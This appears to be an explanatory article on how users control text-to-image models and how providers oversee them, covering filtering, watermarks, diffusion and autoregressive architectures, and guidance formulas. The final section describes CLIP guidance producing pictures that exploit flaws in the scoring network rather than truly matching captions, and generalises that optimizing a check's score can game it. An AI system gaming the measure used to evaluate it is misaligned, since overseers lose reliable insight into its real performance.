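# Controllability and Human Oversight of Text-to-Image Models

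## What control and oversight of an image generator mean

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Researchers at the University of Toronto built the first modern one in 2015, and its pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels. OpenAI's DALL-E brought the technique to wide public attention in January 2021, and within two years several companies had models whose best output came close to photographs. People now make 4 billion images a week with one company's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). That is about 6,600 a second, far too many for people to review individually.

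Control is a user's ability to make the output match their intent. Oversight is the ability of people, or of checks they set up, to see, judge, stop or correct what a model produces.

### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a red cube on a blue sphere, seen from above" into a commercial service. The text goes first to the provider, the company that runs the model and sets the rules for its use. According to its developer guide, *Image generation*, OpenAI filters every prompt and every finished picture against its content policy. The guide's example of a request that fails is a poster humiliating a coworker with insulting captions. The cube prompt passes, and many services then have a language model rewrite the prompt before generating the image.

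The text encoder, a neural network, then turns the words into vectors, long lists of numbers that the image generator can use. *Controllable Generation with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the different sources designers have used for this network. OpenAI trained one from scratch for GLIDE, an early model of 2022. Google used an existing language model, unchanged, for Imagen. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model that anyone can download, first used the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. In all three, the generator receives only the vectors, not the sentence itself. If the vectors don't clearly record which colour belongs to which solid, the user may well get a blue cube.

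The generator then computes the image, either by starting from random noise and removing it step by step (a diffusion model) or by predicting the image one piece after another (an autoregressive model). Stable Diffusion removes noise from a latent, a compressed numerical version of the image. In its first version, the generator works on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which a decoder then expands into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. GLIDE and Imagen remove noise directly from the pixels.

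The provider also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. When OpenAI blocks a request, it tells the developer whether the prompt or the image triggered the block and gives a coarse label such as "harassment" or "violence", but it does not disclose its classifiers' scores. If the picture passes, OpenAI adds a record of origin to the file in the C2PA format and an invisible watermark before delivering it, as described in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The user directly controls only the prompt in this process.

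### What ten words leave open

The prompt has ten words to describe an image that, at an ordinary size, has about a million pixels. Those words specify two shapes, two colours and a relation between the solids. They specify the viewpoint only loosely, since "from above" could mean straight down or from the height of someone standing at a table. They don't specify the sizes, materials, light, background or what the sphere rests on.

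Longer prompts convey more of what a user wants, but not all of it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a prompt specifying every object, shadow and texture might need as much detail as the pixels themselves. They don't consider this a defect, because a good prompt states only what is essential, but problems arise when the user leaves out something that matters. In their example, a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more than the food, and the model can't tell that from the request.

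For its January 2025 report on whether AI output can have a human author, the U.S. Copyright Office prompted an image generator for a cat with glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture included the glasses and pipe but not the highly detailed wooden surroundings that the prompt also requested. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office as saying that the system "filled in the gaps" elsewhere. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression among these gaps. The picture also contained a human hand that the prompt had not mentioned. The Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then generally available, give users too little control to count as authors. This is a legal judgement rather than a measurement, but the example shows two distinct failures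 of control, since the system ignored the instruction about the wood and added a hand without being instructed to.

When a prompt leaves details unspecified, the model's training may supply them. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) notes that "a doctor" may consistently yield a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may always yield a tall, white, tiered one. The paper calls this attribute hallucination, which it defines as covering any attribute in the image that the prompt does not imply. Taken literally, this definition makes every image a hallucination, since even a cube must have some size and lighting. It is more useful for gaps that a model fills the same way every time. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in Midjourney, a commercial generator. Its analysis of more than 750,000 images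 found closely similar pictures recurring across unrelated prompts.

Chance also determines some of what the prompt leaves unspecified. A diffusion model starts each image from different random noise, so the same ten words produce a different cube each time.

The provider can also fill it by rewriting the prompt. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for a grey tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear which animal wears the scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter. It also makes both animals "cute and friendly" and the style heartwarming, which the user didn't ask for but might well like.

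An example in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* shows how much images can vary within such a gap. The prompt describes a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. OpenAI ran it once at each level of the complexity setting, which controls how much the model plans before rendering. The trophy had a crown at the low level and a laurel wreath at the medium level, where the shirts also had crests. Both images had a large banner in front of the team, but at the high level the sign was in the stands. All three images contained the word "CHAMPIONS", which the prompt never requested as lettering. With only one image per level, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the setting and how much from chance.

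A system can show the user what a prompt leaves open, or ask about it, instead of filling the gap silently. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022), an early statement of the problem, proposed that systems consider keeping a text's vagueness visible in the picture or producing a range of images that covers its possible readings. The prototype in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) asks the user questions before drawing and displays its current assumptions as a graph that the user can edit. Because questions try users' patience, Pranav M R and colleagues value each one by how much its answer would improve the best achievable result. They trained a language model to recover as much missing detail as possible from a limited number of questions. In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped users match a reference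 picture more closely and needed fewer questions.

### Levels of control

Text prompts are the most familiar way to control an image generator, but they are also the least precise. Users who want more precision can use several other methods, which differ in what they let them specify and how much work they take.

Sampling settings control how the model picks an image from those it could produce. The simplest is the seed, a number that fixes the random starting noise. Its value has no meaning, so raising it from 7 to 8 does not shift the image in a particular direction, such as making it bluer. Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images* explains that Imagen returns the same image when the prompt, settings and seed are the same. A user can therefore keep the seed fixed, change one word of the prompt, and see what that word does.

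Users can show where things go with a sketch or layout. For the cube and the sphere, a rough square drawn over a circle would specify size, position and overlap at once, while describing them in text might take a paragraph. In September 2026 OpenAI added a tool called Sketch to ChatGPT, in which users draw a guide for the final image.

Example images can show a model what is hard to describe in words. Cao and colleagues name two such cases, a person the model has never seen and a distinctive art style. If the red cube should be a particular scuffed toy block, a photograph will specify it better than any list of adjectives.

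A user can edit an existing picture by marking a region with a mask, circling an object on a transparent overlay, or typing what should change. OpenAI cautions that its models use a mask as guidance and may not follow its exact outline, and that they may have difficulty placing elements precisely when layout matters. If part of the image must stay identical pixel for pixel, the company advises pasting the approved edit back into the original.

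The deepest level of control is over the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it produces. A user can train a finished model further on a small collection of pictures (fine-tuning), or attach a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without altering the original ones. The model can then draw the toy block in any scene without a photograph each time.

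### Hosted services and open weights

Where the model runs largely determines how many of these levels a user can reach. A hosted service runs the model on the provider's computers, and the user sends a request and gets back an image or a refusal. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Of the early models, GLIDE and Stable Diffusion were open-weight, while Imagen and DALL-E 2 were not. Ideogram kept its first versions proprietary but released version 4.0 under a permissive licence in June 2026.

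| Level of control | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Yes, subject to the provider's checks and often its rewriting | Yes, and the user decides whether to add checks or rewriting |
| Seed and other sampling settings | Varies: Google documents a seed for Imagen, OpenAI's settings table for GPT-Image-2.6 has none | Yes |
| Sketches and layouts | Yes, in the forms the provider has built | Yes, including new forms that users train themselves |
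| Example images | Yes, as uploads | Yes, as uploads or as training material |
| Edits to a finished image | Yes, by mask, overlay or instruction | Yes |
| Changes to the weights | Typically no | Yes |

Researchers have found several ways to make a diffusion model follow input other than text, which Cao and colleagues sort by mechanism. Some methods add an encoder for the new kind of input. Others retrain the model's weights or text vectors, change its internal attention maps while it runs, or use a second network to steer each step towards the wanted result. Cao and colleagues credit the release of powerful open models with speeding up this research. All of these methods need access to the inside of the model, so the customer of a hosted service gets one only if the provider builds it in. Some providers do this, including Google, whose interface for developers has a switch for ControlNet,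 a method that makes a diffusion model follow a map such as an outline, as Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.aiplatform.v1.schema.predict.params* shows.

### Where control and oversight part ways

Control belongs to the person making the picture, while oversight belongs mostly to other people. The provider of a hosted service sees the prompt and the image, and can refuse either. Regulators usually work through general rules rather than on individual pictures. The public often doesn't know the prompt and has only the finished image and any mark on it to go by.

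Hosted services often involve another party, the developer who builds an app on the model. Providers leave some oversight to this developer. OpenAI offers a less restrictive setting for its filter. Google lets the developer choose among three filter thresholds and decide whether generated images may show people of any age, only adults, or nobody. If the developer chooses "nobody", the app can't generate the family breakfast, however well the user describes it.

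Sometimes one measure serves both control and oversight. OpenAI returns its rewritten version of the prompt with the image, and Google does the same for models that rewrite prompts. Developers can therefore see what the provider added, and their apps can show the text to users. Google also lets developers turn the rewriting off.

Control and oversight can conflict, as the seed setting in Google's Imagen shows. By default, Imagen adds a digital watermark, SynthID, to each picture so that people can later verify its origin. According to Google Cloud, the seed works only if the developer turns the watermark off. A developer who wants to generate the same picture twice must therefore give up the mark that would help others recognise it as generated. Google gives no reason for the restriction. A watermark applied identically each time would leave the image just as repeatable, so the conflict probably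 comes from how this service is built rather than from seeds themselves. Users of open-weight models do not face this conflict, because whoever runs the model can fix the seed and also leave out the watermark.

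## How autoregressive and diffusion models make an image

Most image generators are either autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, or diffusion models, which remove noise from the whole image at once. This difference affects control because it determines what exists halfway through generation, and so what a person or program can still change.

### DALL-E and images as codes

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. Predicting them one at a time would take an enormous amount of memory, and much of the model's capacity would go into fine texture that does little to make an object recognizable. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind OpenAI's first DALL-E, therefore compresses the images first. A network trained on images without captions turns each image into a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 codes, each chosen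 from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192. A matching decoder turns the codes back into pixels.

The compression loses detail. In the paper's comparisons of original and decoded images, the texture of a cat's fur and the writing on a storefront were sometimes distorted or missing. This happens with no prompt involved, so a user who wanted a legible shop sign couldn't fix it with better wording.

The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 250 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. It had 12 billion parameters. Each training example was a single sequence, with up to 256 text tokens (words or parts of words) followed by the 1,024 image codes. The model splits the probability of a whole picture into a product of smaller predictions:

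$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{1024} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $x_i$ is the code at position $i$. To draw a red cube on a blue sphere, the model first computes a probability for each of the 8,192 codes that could fill the top left cell. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and moves on to the next cell. After the model has filled all 1,024 cells, the decoder turns the codes into pixels. If the early codes put the top of the cube too far to the left, the later codes have to fit that placement, because the model doesn't change codes it has already picked.

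Besides writing the prompt, a user of such a model can adjust the temperature, which sets how strongly the random choice favours the most likely codes. The user can also supply the codes for the top rows of a picture and have the model complete the rest. Because every run gives a different picture, the user can generate many and keep the best.

DALL-E's researchers automated that last option with CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and its own caption produce vectors pointing in similar directions, while mismatched pairs don't. *ZeroCap* (2021) describes the usual way to classify an image with CLIP, which is to pick the best match among sentences of the form "This is an image of X". DALL-E's researchers instead generated 512 pictures from a single caption and kept those that CLIP scored highest.

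This selection makes DALL-E's published results look better than a user would get from one attempt. In a comparison with DF-GAN, an earlier system, panels of five people judged DALL-E's picture more realistic in 90% of cases and a better match to the caption in 93.3%. But each DALL-E picture was the best of 512, so those percentages measure the generator and the selection together.

### Parti

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2022) introduced Google's Parti, which keeps DALL-E's two stages and also represents an image with 1,024 codes. Its main structural change is a separate text encoder, which the researchers first trained on ordinary text and on image-caption pairs. In their early experiments, at 350 to 750 million parameters, this design produced better images than a single network that handled text and image codes in one stream.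 As they scaled it up to 20 billion parameters, image quality and the match with the prompt kept improving.

Parti accepts prompts of up to 128 text tokens. A 67-word description of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* used 92 tokens, so at that rate a prompt can be about 90 words long, enough to describe quite elaborate scenes. The researchers assembled more than 1,600 prompts to test which scenes the model could handle.

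However, the prompt guides the image only up to 256 by 256 pixels. A small separate network then enlarges that image to as much as 1,024 by 1,024 without receiving the text. If a user asks for tiny engraved letters on the cube, this network can only fill them in from whatever detail the smaller image contains.

### How diffusion turns noise into a picture

To train a diffusion model, researchers damage real pictures with noise and teach a network to identify the noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) is the source of the version that most later work builds on. The noising formula, which *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) gives in its compact form, is

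$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size, and $x_t$ is the mixture at step $t$. The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. When $a_t$ is 0.25, for example, the mixture contains the picture at half strength and the noise at about 87% strength. The formula gives the result for any step directly, so training doesn't have to add the noise gradually.

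The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt $c$. It then predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

This objective simplifies one that researchers derived from probability theory. According to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), the simplified version also produces better images, which helps explain why it became so widely used.

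Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current picture, and rearranging the first formula gives a guess at the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

The sampler doesn't jump straight to this guess. Early on, the guess is a blur, since many different pictures could lie behind the same noise. The sampler takes a small step towards it instead, then adds a little fresh noise. *Microscopy image reconstruction with physics-informed denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2023) contains the formula for the centre of that step, which becomes the following when the guess stands in for the unknown original:

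$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\beta_t}{1-a_t}\,\hat{x}_0 + \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,(1-a_{t-1})}{1-a_t}\,x_t$$

The symbol $\beta_t$ is the amount of noise that belongs to this step. Suppose $\beta_t$ is 0.1 and $a_t$ is 0.27 before the step and 0.30 after it. The guess then has a weight of about 0.08 and the current noisy picture a weight of 0.91. A bad guess does limited damage because its weight is small and the network makes a new guess at the next step from a slightly cleaner picture. During the run, large shapes settle first and fine texture comes last.

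A user who runs the model can choose the seed and the number of steps. More steps take longer but, up to a point, usually give a cleaner image.

### GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen

The first three large text-to-image diffusion models differ mainly in how they represent the prompt. All three first generate an image of 64 by 64 pixels, then use further diffusion models to enlarge it.

OpenAI's GLIDE feeds the output of its own text encoder directly to the diffusion network. Users could adjust how strongly the prompt influenced the image (guidance) and repaint a masked part of a picture. OpenAI published only a smaller version trained on filtered data. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GLIDE's pictures to DALL-E's, even when OpenAI used CLIP to select the best of DALL-E's samples.

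DALL-E 2 adds a step between the prompt and the picture. A model called the prior maps the prompt to a CLIP image vector, which summarizes what a matching picture would contain. A diffusion decoder then draws a picture that fits the vector. Users can also take the vector from an existing image and have the decoder draw variations that keep the subject and style but change the details, or they can blend the vectors of two images.

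The summary loses information, though. OpenAI tested DALL-E 2 on "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and found that it confused the colours more often than GLIDE did. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and it can often do that by detecting cubes, red and blue in an image without recording which cube is which colour.

Imagen gets its text vectors from T5, a language model that Google had trained on text alone. In Imagen's experiments, enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the diffusion network did. This suggests that much of the difficulty in following a prompt lay in representing the sentence rather than in drawing the picture. The two models that enlarge Imagen's pictures, from 64 to 256 pixels and then to 1,024, also receive the text, so the prompt can still affect fine detail, unlike in Parti.

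Users of Imagen can control little beyond the prompt and the sampling settings. Unlike DALL-E 2, Imagen has no image vector that can be taken from another picture.

### Stable Diffusion and work in latents

Removing noise from full-size pictures is slow, so Stable Diffusion removes it from latents instead, a method called latent diffusion. The first version's latents form a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, which reduces the picture's 786,432 values to 16,384, a factor of 48. Unlike DALL-E's codes, these numbers can take any value, so the sampler can adjust them gradually.

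The prompt influences the image through cross-attention. For each cell in the grid, the network computes a weight for every token in the prompt and uses those weights to average the tokens' vectors. A cell where the sphere is forming should give a lot of weight to "blue" and "sphere". If the cube's cells also give weight to "blue", the user may get a blue cube. The first version's CLIP text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so the end of a long prompt can be cut off.

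Smaller latents made it practical to run Stable Diffusion on a home graphics card, and Stability AI, which released it in 2022, published the weights. Users could therefore change the seed, the denoising steps and the attention weights, and train the network further. Compression still limits their control, because each latent cell covers 8 by 8 pixels. The decoder may have to reconstruct a distant face or a line of small print from only a few cells.

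### Straight paths from noise to image

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, replaced the noising formula with a simpler one. In flow matching, as both models use it, the picture and the noise mix in a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network predicts the direction of the line, $v = \epsilon - x_0$, and training again reduces the squared error. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and moves against the predicted direction:

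$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

The sampler needs a series of steps because its path bends. Lines between different pictures and different noise cross, and at a crossing the network can only predict their average direction. If the prediction were perfect and each path straight, a single step with $h=1$ would be enough. Developers can train a faster model to imitate the slower one, as Black Forest Labs did for a version of FLUX that needs only one to four steps. This helps users who want quick previews but leaves fewer points at which to correct the image.

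Stable Diffusion 3 uses three text encoders: two CLIP models and T5. Its network processes text and image together, so the vectors for the words change along with the picture. Users short of memory can leave out T5, though this harms lettering the most. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, has 12 billion parameters and combines one CLIP encoder with T5. The company published the weights of two versions and offered the strongest only through its own service.

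### Correcting a picture while it forms

Halfway through a diffusion run, the whole picture exists in rough form. A program can take the current guess $\hat{x}_0$, measure how far it is from what the user wants, and adjust the predicted noise before the next step:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + s\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error, such as the distance between the cube's position and the place the user marked. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell$ shows how each value in the noisy picture must change to increase that error, and the formula changes the values in the opposite direction with strength $s$. The generator needs no new training because the correction comes entirely from outside it.

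In the first steps, the guess is often too blurry to measure reliably. By the last steps, the layout is nearly fixed, so a correction can change the cube's surface but barely move it. A strong correction can also produce odd patterns that lower the measured error without improving the picture.

Halfway through generation, a model like DALL-E has fixed the top 16 rows of codes and has not yet generated the bottom 16. A program can still change the probabilities of the next code, but only the top half of the picture is available for assessing the composition. The program can also discard the picture and generate another; choosing the best of 512 pictures is a form of this. Autoregressive models can therefore be steered during generation, but mistakes that show only in the whole picture are harder to correct.

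The advantage of autoregressive models is that a prompt, an uploaded photograph and an earlier draft can all go in the same sequence as the new picture, once a tokenizer has turned the pictures into codes. The probability formula stays the same, and only the context $c$ gets longer. A request such as "Make the cube from my photo slightly darker than last time" then refers to images already in the context. Older diffusion models generally needed an extra encoder or further training for each new kind of input. The difference has narrowed because newer diffusion models also process text and reference images together with the picture.

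### Image generation inside language models

OpenAI switched from diffusion to autoregressive image generation in March 2025. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 were diffusion models, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". A system card is a company's report on a model's behaviour and safety tests. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) adds that the company trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text, so it learned how images relate to text and to each other, not only how to draw a picture for a caption.

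The main gain for users was being able to edit images through conversation. They could upload a photo of a cat, ask for a detective hat and a monocle, and then ask for the same cat in a video game. OpenAI also said the model could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, compared with 5 to 8 for other systems. Its demonstration was a grid of 16 items labeled "Best of 5", and other examples on the page were the best of 8 or about 16. Those numbers are far lower than the 512 samples behind DALL-E's pictures, but getting a good picture still involved choosing among several attempts.

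The AI newsletter Interconnects considers the consequences for the provider more important. When ChatGPT passed requests to DALL-E, a separate model made the images. When the generator is built into the chat model, a company can shape the images in the same training that shapes the rest of the model's behaviour.

It is less clear how GPT-4o turns its predictions into pixels. One of OpenAI's example pictures shows a whiteboard with the text "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". The text comes from the picture's prompt, not a technical description, but it suggests that an autoregressive model plans the image and a diffusion model renders it. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* describes the final image as building up line by line from the top. That fits a model that predicts codes in order, but a diffusion decoder working on one strip at a time could look the same.

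OpenAI has published even less about the design of the later models. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web, reason about the request and produce several images from one prompt. It doesn't describe the network. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) names broad sources of training data, including public internet material, data from partners and content from users, but doesn't give the model's architecture or size. It is reasonable to infer from its predecessor that GPT Image 2.6, released in November 2026, is still at least partly autoregressive.

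"Native" may also mean something different now. In OpenAI's interface for building conversational apps, a developer specifies a language model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and an image model, such as GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, which the language model calls as a tool. OpenAI doesn't explain there whether the two share weights or internal representations. If only text and image files pass between them, the arrangement is closer to the old one with DALL-E than the word "native" suggests.

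The settings of GPT-Image-2.6 give few clues about whether it is an autoregressive or a diffusion model. Developers can choose the image's size, the level of visual detail and how much the model plans before rendering. OpenAI warns that more planning can help with complex layouts but can also introduce unwanted changes. Custom dimensions must be multiples of 16 pixels, which suggests that the model works on a grid of patches, but latent diffusion models have similar restrictions, so this doesn't show which type it is. Developers can also receive up to three partial images while they wait, but these are previews and don't give them the access they would need to correct the image step by step.

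Google took the same route with Gemini. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* notes that Google released a similar function shortly before OpenAI's launch. Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models described them as producing images with discrete image tokens, and cited DALL-E and Parti. That description may not apply to the several image models Google has since released under the name Nano Banana, including one based on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

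### What open-weight models reveal

Developers of open-weight models have disclosed much more, partly because anyone who downloads the weights can inspect the network. Qwen-Image, which Alibaba released in August 2025, is a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters. It uses a language model that also accepts pictures instead of CLIP or T5, so the same encoder can process an instruction and the photograph it refers to. FLUX.2, released in November 2025, has a similar design, with 32 billion parameters in its published version, and lets users combine several reference images. Both models use flow matching, so a user who runs them can correct the picture at each step.

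Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, from September 2025, combines the two families in one network of 80 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active at a time. It predicts text one token at a time and produces images by removing noise, with both in the same sequence. A user with enough hardware can therefore give the model a long conversation as context and still intervene while the image forms. None of these three developers released their training images, so when a model always draws a wedding cake white and tiered, outsiders can use the published weights to trace the computation but can't look up which images taught it to do that.

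## Control by words

A diffusion model uses the prompt at every denoising step, mostly through attention. In cross-attention, the network computes a query vector $q_i$ for each cell $i$ of the forming image, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ for each token $j$ of the prompt. The weight that cell $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

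where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key. The cell then receives the sum of the value vectors, multiplied by these weights. Suppose the scaled products for one cell are 1 for "red", 2 for "cube", 3 for "blue" and 4 for "sphere". Leaving out the prompt's other tokens, the weights are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, so the cell mostly receives information about the sphere and its colour.

Cao and colleagues report that Imagen's developers compared several ways of feeding text to the generator and found that cross-attention worked best. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) instead adds the text vectors to attention layers in which the image cells also attend to one another. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 go further with joint attention, in which text tokens and image cells form one sequence and each element can attend to all the others.

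Attention makes the prompt available to the network but doesn't force the picture to match it. During training, the network can often predict the noise well from the noisy picture alone, so it may learn to rely only weakly on the caption. Guidance increases the prompt's influence during generation.

### Guidance with a classifier

The first widely used form of guidance relied on a second network, a classifier that estimates how likely a noisy picture $x_t$ is to show a given class $c$. Bayes' rule gives $p(x_t \mid c) \propto p(x_t)\,p(c \mid x_t)$. Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum:

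$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

The noise prediction of a diffusion model is approximately $-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\nabla \log p(x_t)$, so a sampler can add the classifier's term directly to it:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

This is the formula for correcting a picture while it forms, with $-\log p(c \mid x_t)$ as the error to reduce. Bayes' rule implies a strength $s$ of 1, but Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) found in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* that this was too weak for a model trained without class labels. The classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the right class, but they didn't look like that class to a person. Larger values of $s$ raised this estimate to nearly 100% and produced, for example, recognizable corgis.

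Guidance of strength $s$ is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$, so a larger $s$ concentrates the samples on the pictures that the classifier recognizes most easily. Dhariwal and Nichol measured the trade-off with a model that also received class labels. Increasing the strength from 0 (no guidance) to 1 and then 10 raised the share of generated pictures that resembled real ones from 0.69 to 0.82 and then 0.88, while the share of the real pictures' variety that the model covered fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then 0.32.

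This method requires developers to train the classifier on noisy pictures, so they generally can't use an existing one. A classifier with a fixed list of classes also has no output for a prompt like "a red cube on a blue sphere, seen from above".

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the second network by applying Bayes' rule in reverse. Since $p(c \mid x_t) \propto p(x_t \mid c)/p(x_t)$, the classifier's gradient is the difference between two gradients that a diffusion model can estimate itself, one with the prompt and one without it. Substituting that difference into the formula above, with $w$ as the strength, gives

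$$e = e_{\text{empty}} + w\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

where $e_{\text{prompt}}$ is the noise prediction for the user's prompt and $e_{\text{empty}}$ is the prediction for an empty prompt. To make both available from one network, developers delete the caption from some training examples. Ho and Salimans found that deleting 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, while deleting half gave worse results. OpenAI used 20% for GLIDE.

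Take a picture with only two values. Let $e_{\text{empty}} = (0.2, 0.5)$, $e_{\text{prompt}} = (0.4, 0.4)$ and $w = 7.5$, a common default for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompt changes the prediction by $(0.2, -0.1)$, and the sampler multiplies that change by 7.5:

$$e = (0.2, 0.5) + 7.5 \times (0.2, -0.1) = (1.7, -0.25)$$

With $w = 0$ the sampler would ignore the prompt, and with $w = 1$ it would use the ordinary prediction $(0.4, 0.4)$. With $w = 7.5$ the first value is more than four times as large as in either prediction, and the second has changed sign. The sampler gets these values by extending the line between the network's two predictions far beyond the ordinary one, so the network itself never predicted them.

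The derivation assumes perfect predictions. Ho and Salimans point out that with a real network, the difference between the two predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier. The support for the method therefore comes from experiments. The method also runs the network twice per step, which roughly doubles the computation.

### What strong guidance costs

Ho and Salimans tested the method on models that generate pictures from class labels rather than sentences. The table gives their results for 128×128-pixel pictures. Their strength values are one lower than those in the table because they write the formula differently. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, so both unnatural pictures and missing variety increase it. The Inception Score rises when a classifier recognizes the generated objects with confidence.

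| Strength $w$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance makes the objects in generated pictures easier to recognize and the set of pictures as a whole more like the real one. With more guidance, the objects keep getting easier to recognize, but the set looks less like the real one. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) illustrates the reason with points on a plane, where guidance removes the outliers but also gathers the remaining samples near the centre of the distribution.

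Strongly guided pictures also tend to have oversaturated colours, probably because multiplying the difference, as in the worked example, can push values outside the range of natural pictures.

A user who judges one picture at a time can easily miss the loss of variety. GLIDE had its best FID at a guidance strength of 1.5, but OpenAI's human judges preferred a strength of 3. The loss also affects who and what appears in the pictures. OpenAI found that a small version of GLIDE drew more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and that guidance amplified the model's biases. If most of the doctors in the training pictures are men, a user who raises the strength to make a picture look more clearly like a doctor may also get fewer women.

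### Negative prompts

A negative prompt is a description of what the picture should not contain. The software puts the prediction for this text in place of the one for the empty prompt:

$$e = e_{\text{negative}} + w\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{negative}})$$

If $e_{\text{negative}}$ is $(0.3, 0.2)$ and the other numbers stay the same, the result is $(1.05, 1.7)$ instead of $(1.7, -0.25)$. The sampler now moves away from the unwanted content and towards the prompt in the same step. This takes no extra computation, because guidance already requires two predictions.

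When $w = 1$, which means no guidance, the negative prediction cancels out of the formula and a negative prompt has no effect. Because $w sets the strength of both texts together, a user who raises it to push harder against "blurry" also pushes harder towards everything in the main prompt. Some models, including the published FLUX.1 versions, learned to imitate guided output with a single prediction per step, so their standard procedure has no second prediction for a negative prompt to replace.

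### CLIP guidance and the human judges

OpenAI also tried CLIP guidance for GLIDE. In this method, CLIP replaces the classifier, and the sampler follows the gradient that raises CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the caption. This works with any sentence, but OpenAI had to train a version of CLIP on noisy pictures.

Nichol and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more realistic or matched the caption better. They converted the answers to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess.

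| What people judged | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the caption | 110.9 | 29.3 | −106.2 |
| Realism | 82.7 | −73.2 | −88.6 |

By the Elo formula, classifier-free guidance should beat CLIP guidance in about 71% of comparisons on realism and 62% on caption match, counting ties as half a win. CLIP guidance improved caption match but did little to improve realism.

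When the researchers scored the pictures automatically, using CLIP, they got the opposite result, with CLIP guidance appearing to follow captions better. They suspected that the guidance was finding pictures that exploit flaws in CLIP, and the human judgements support this. The same can happen whenever a system optimizes the score that people use to check it, including when developers train a model on that score.

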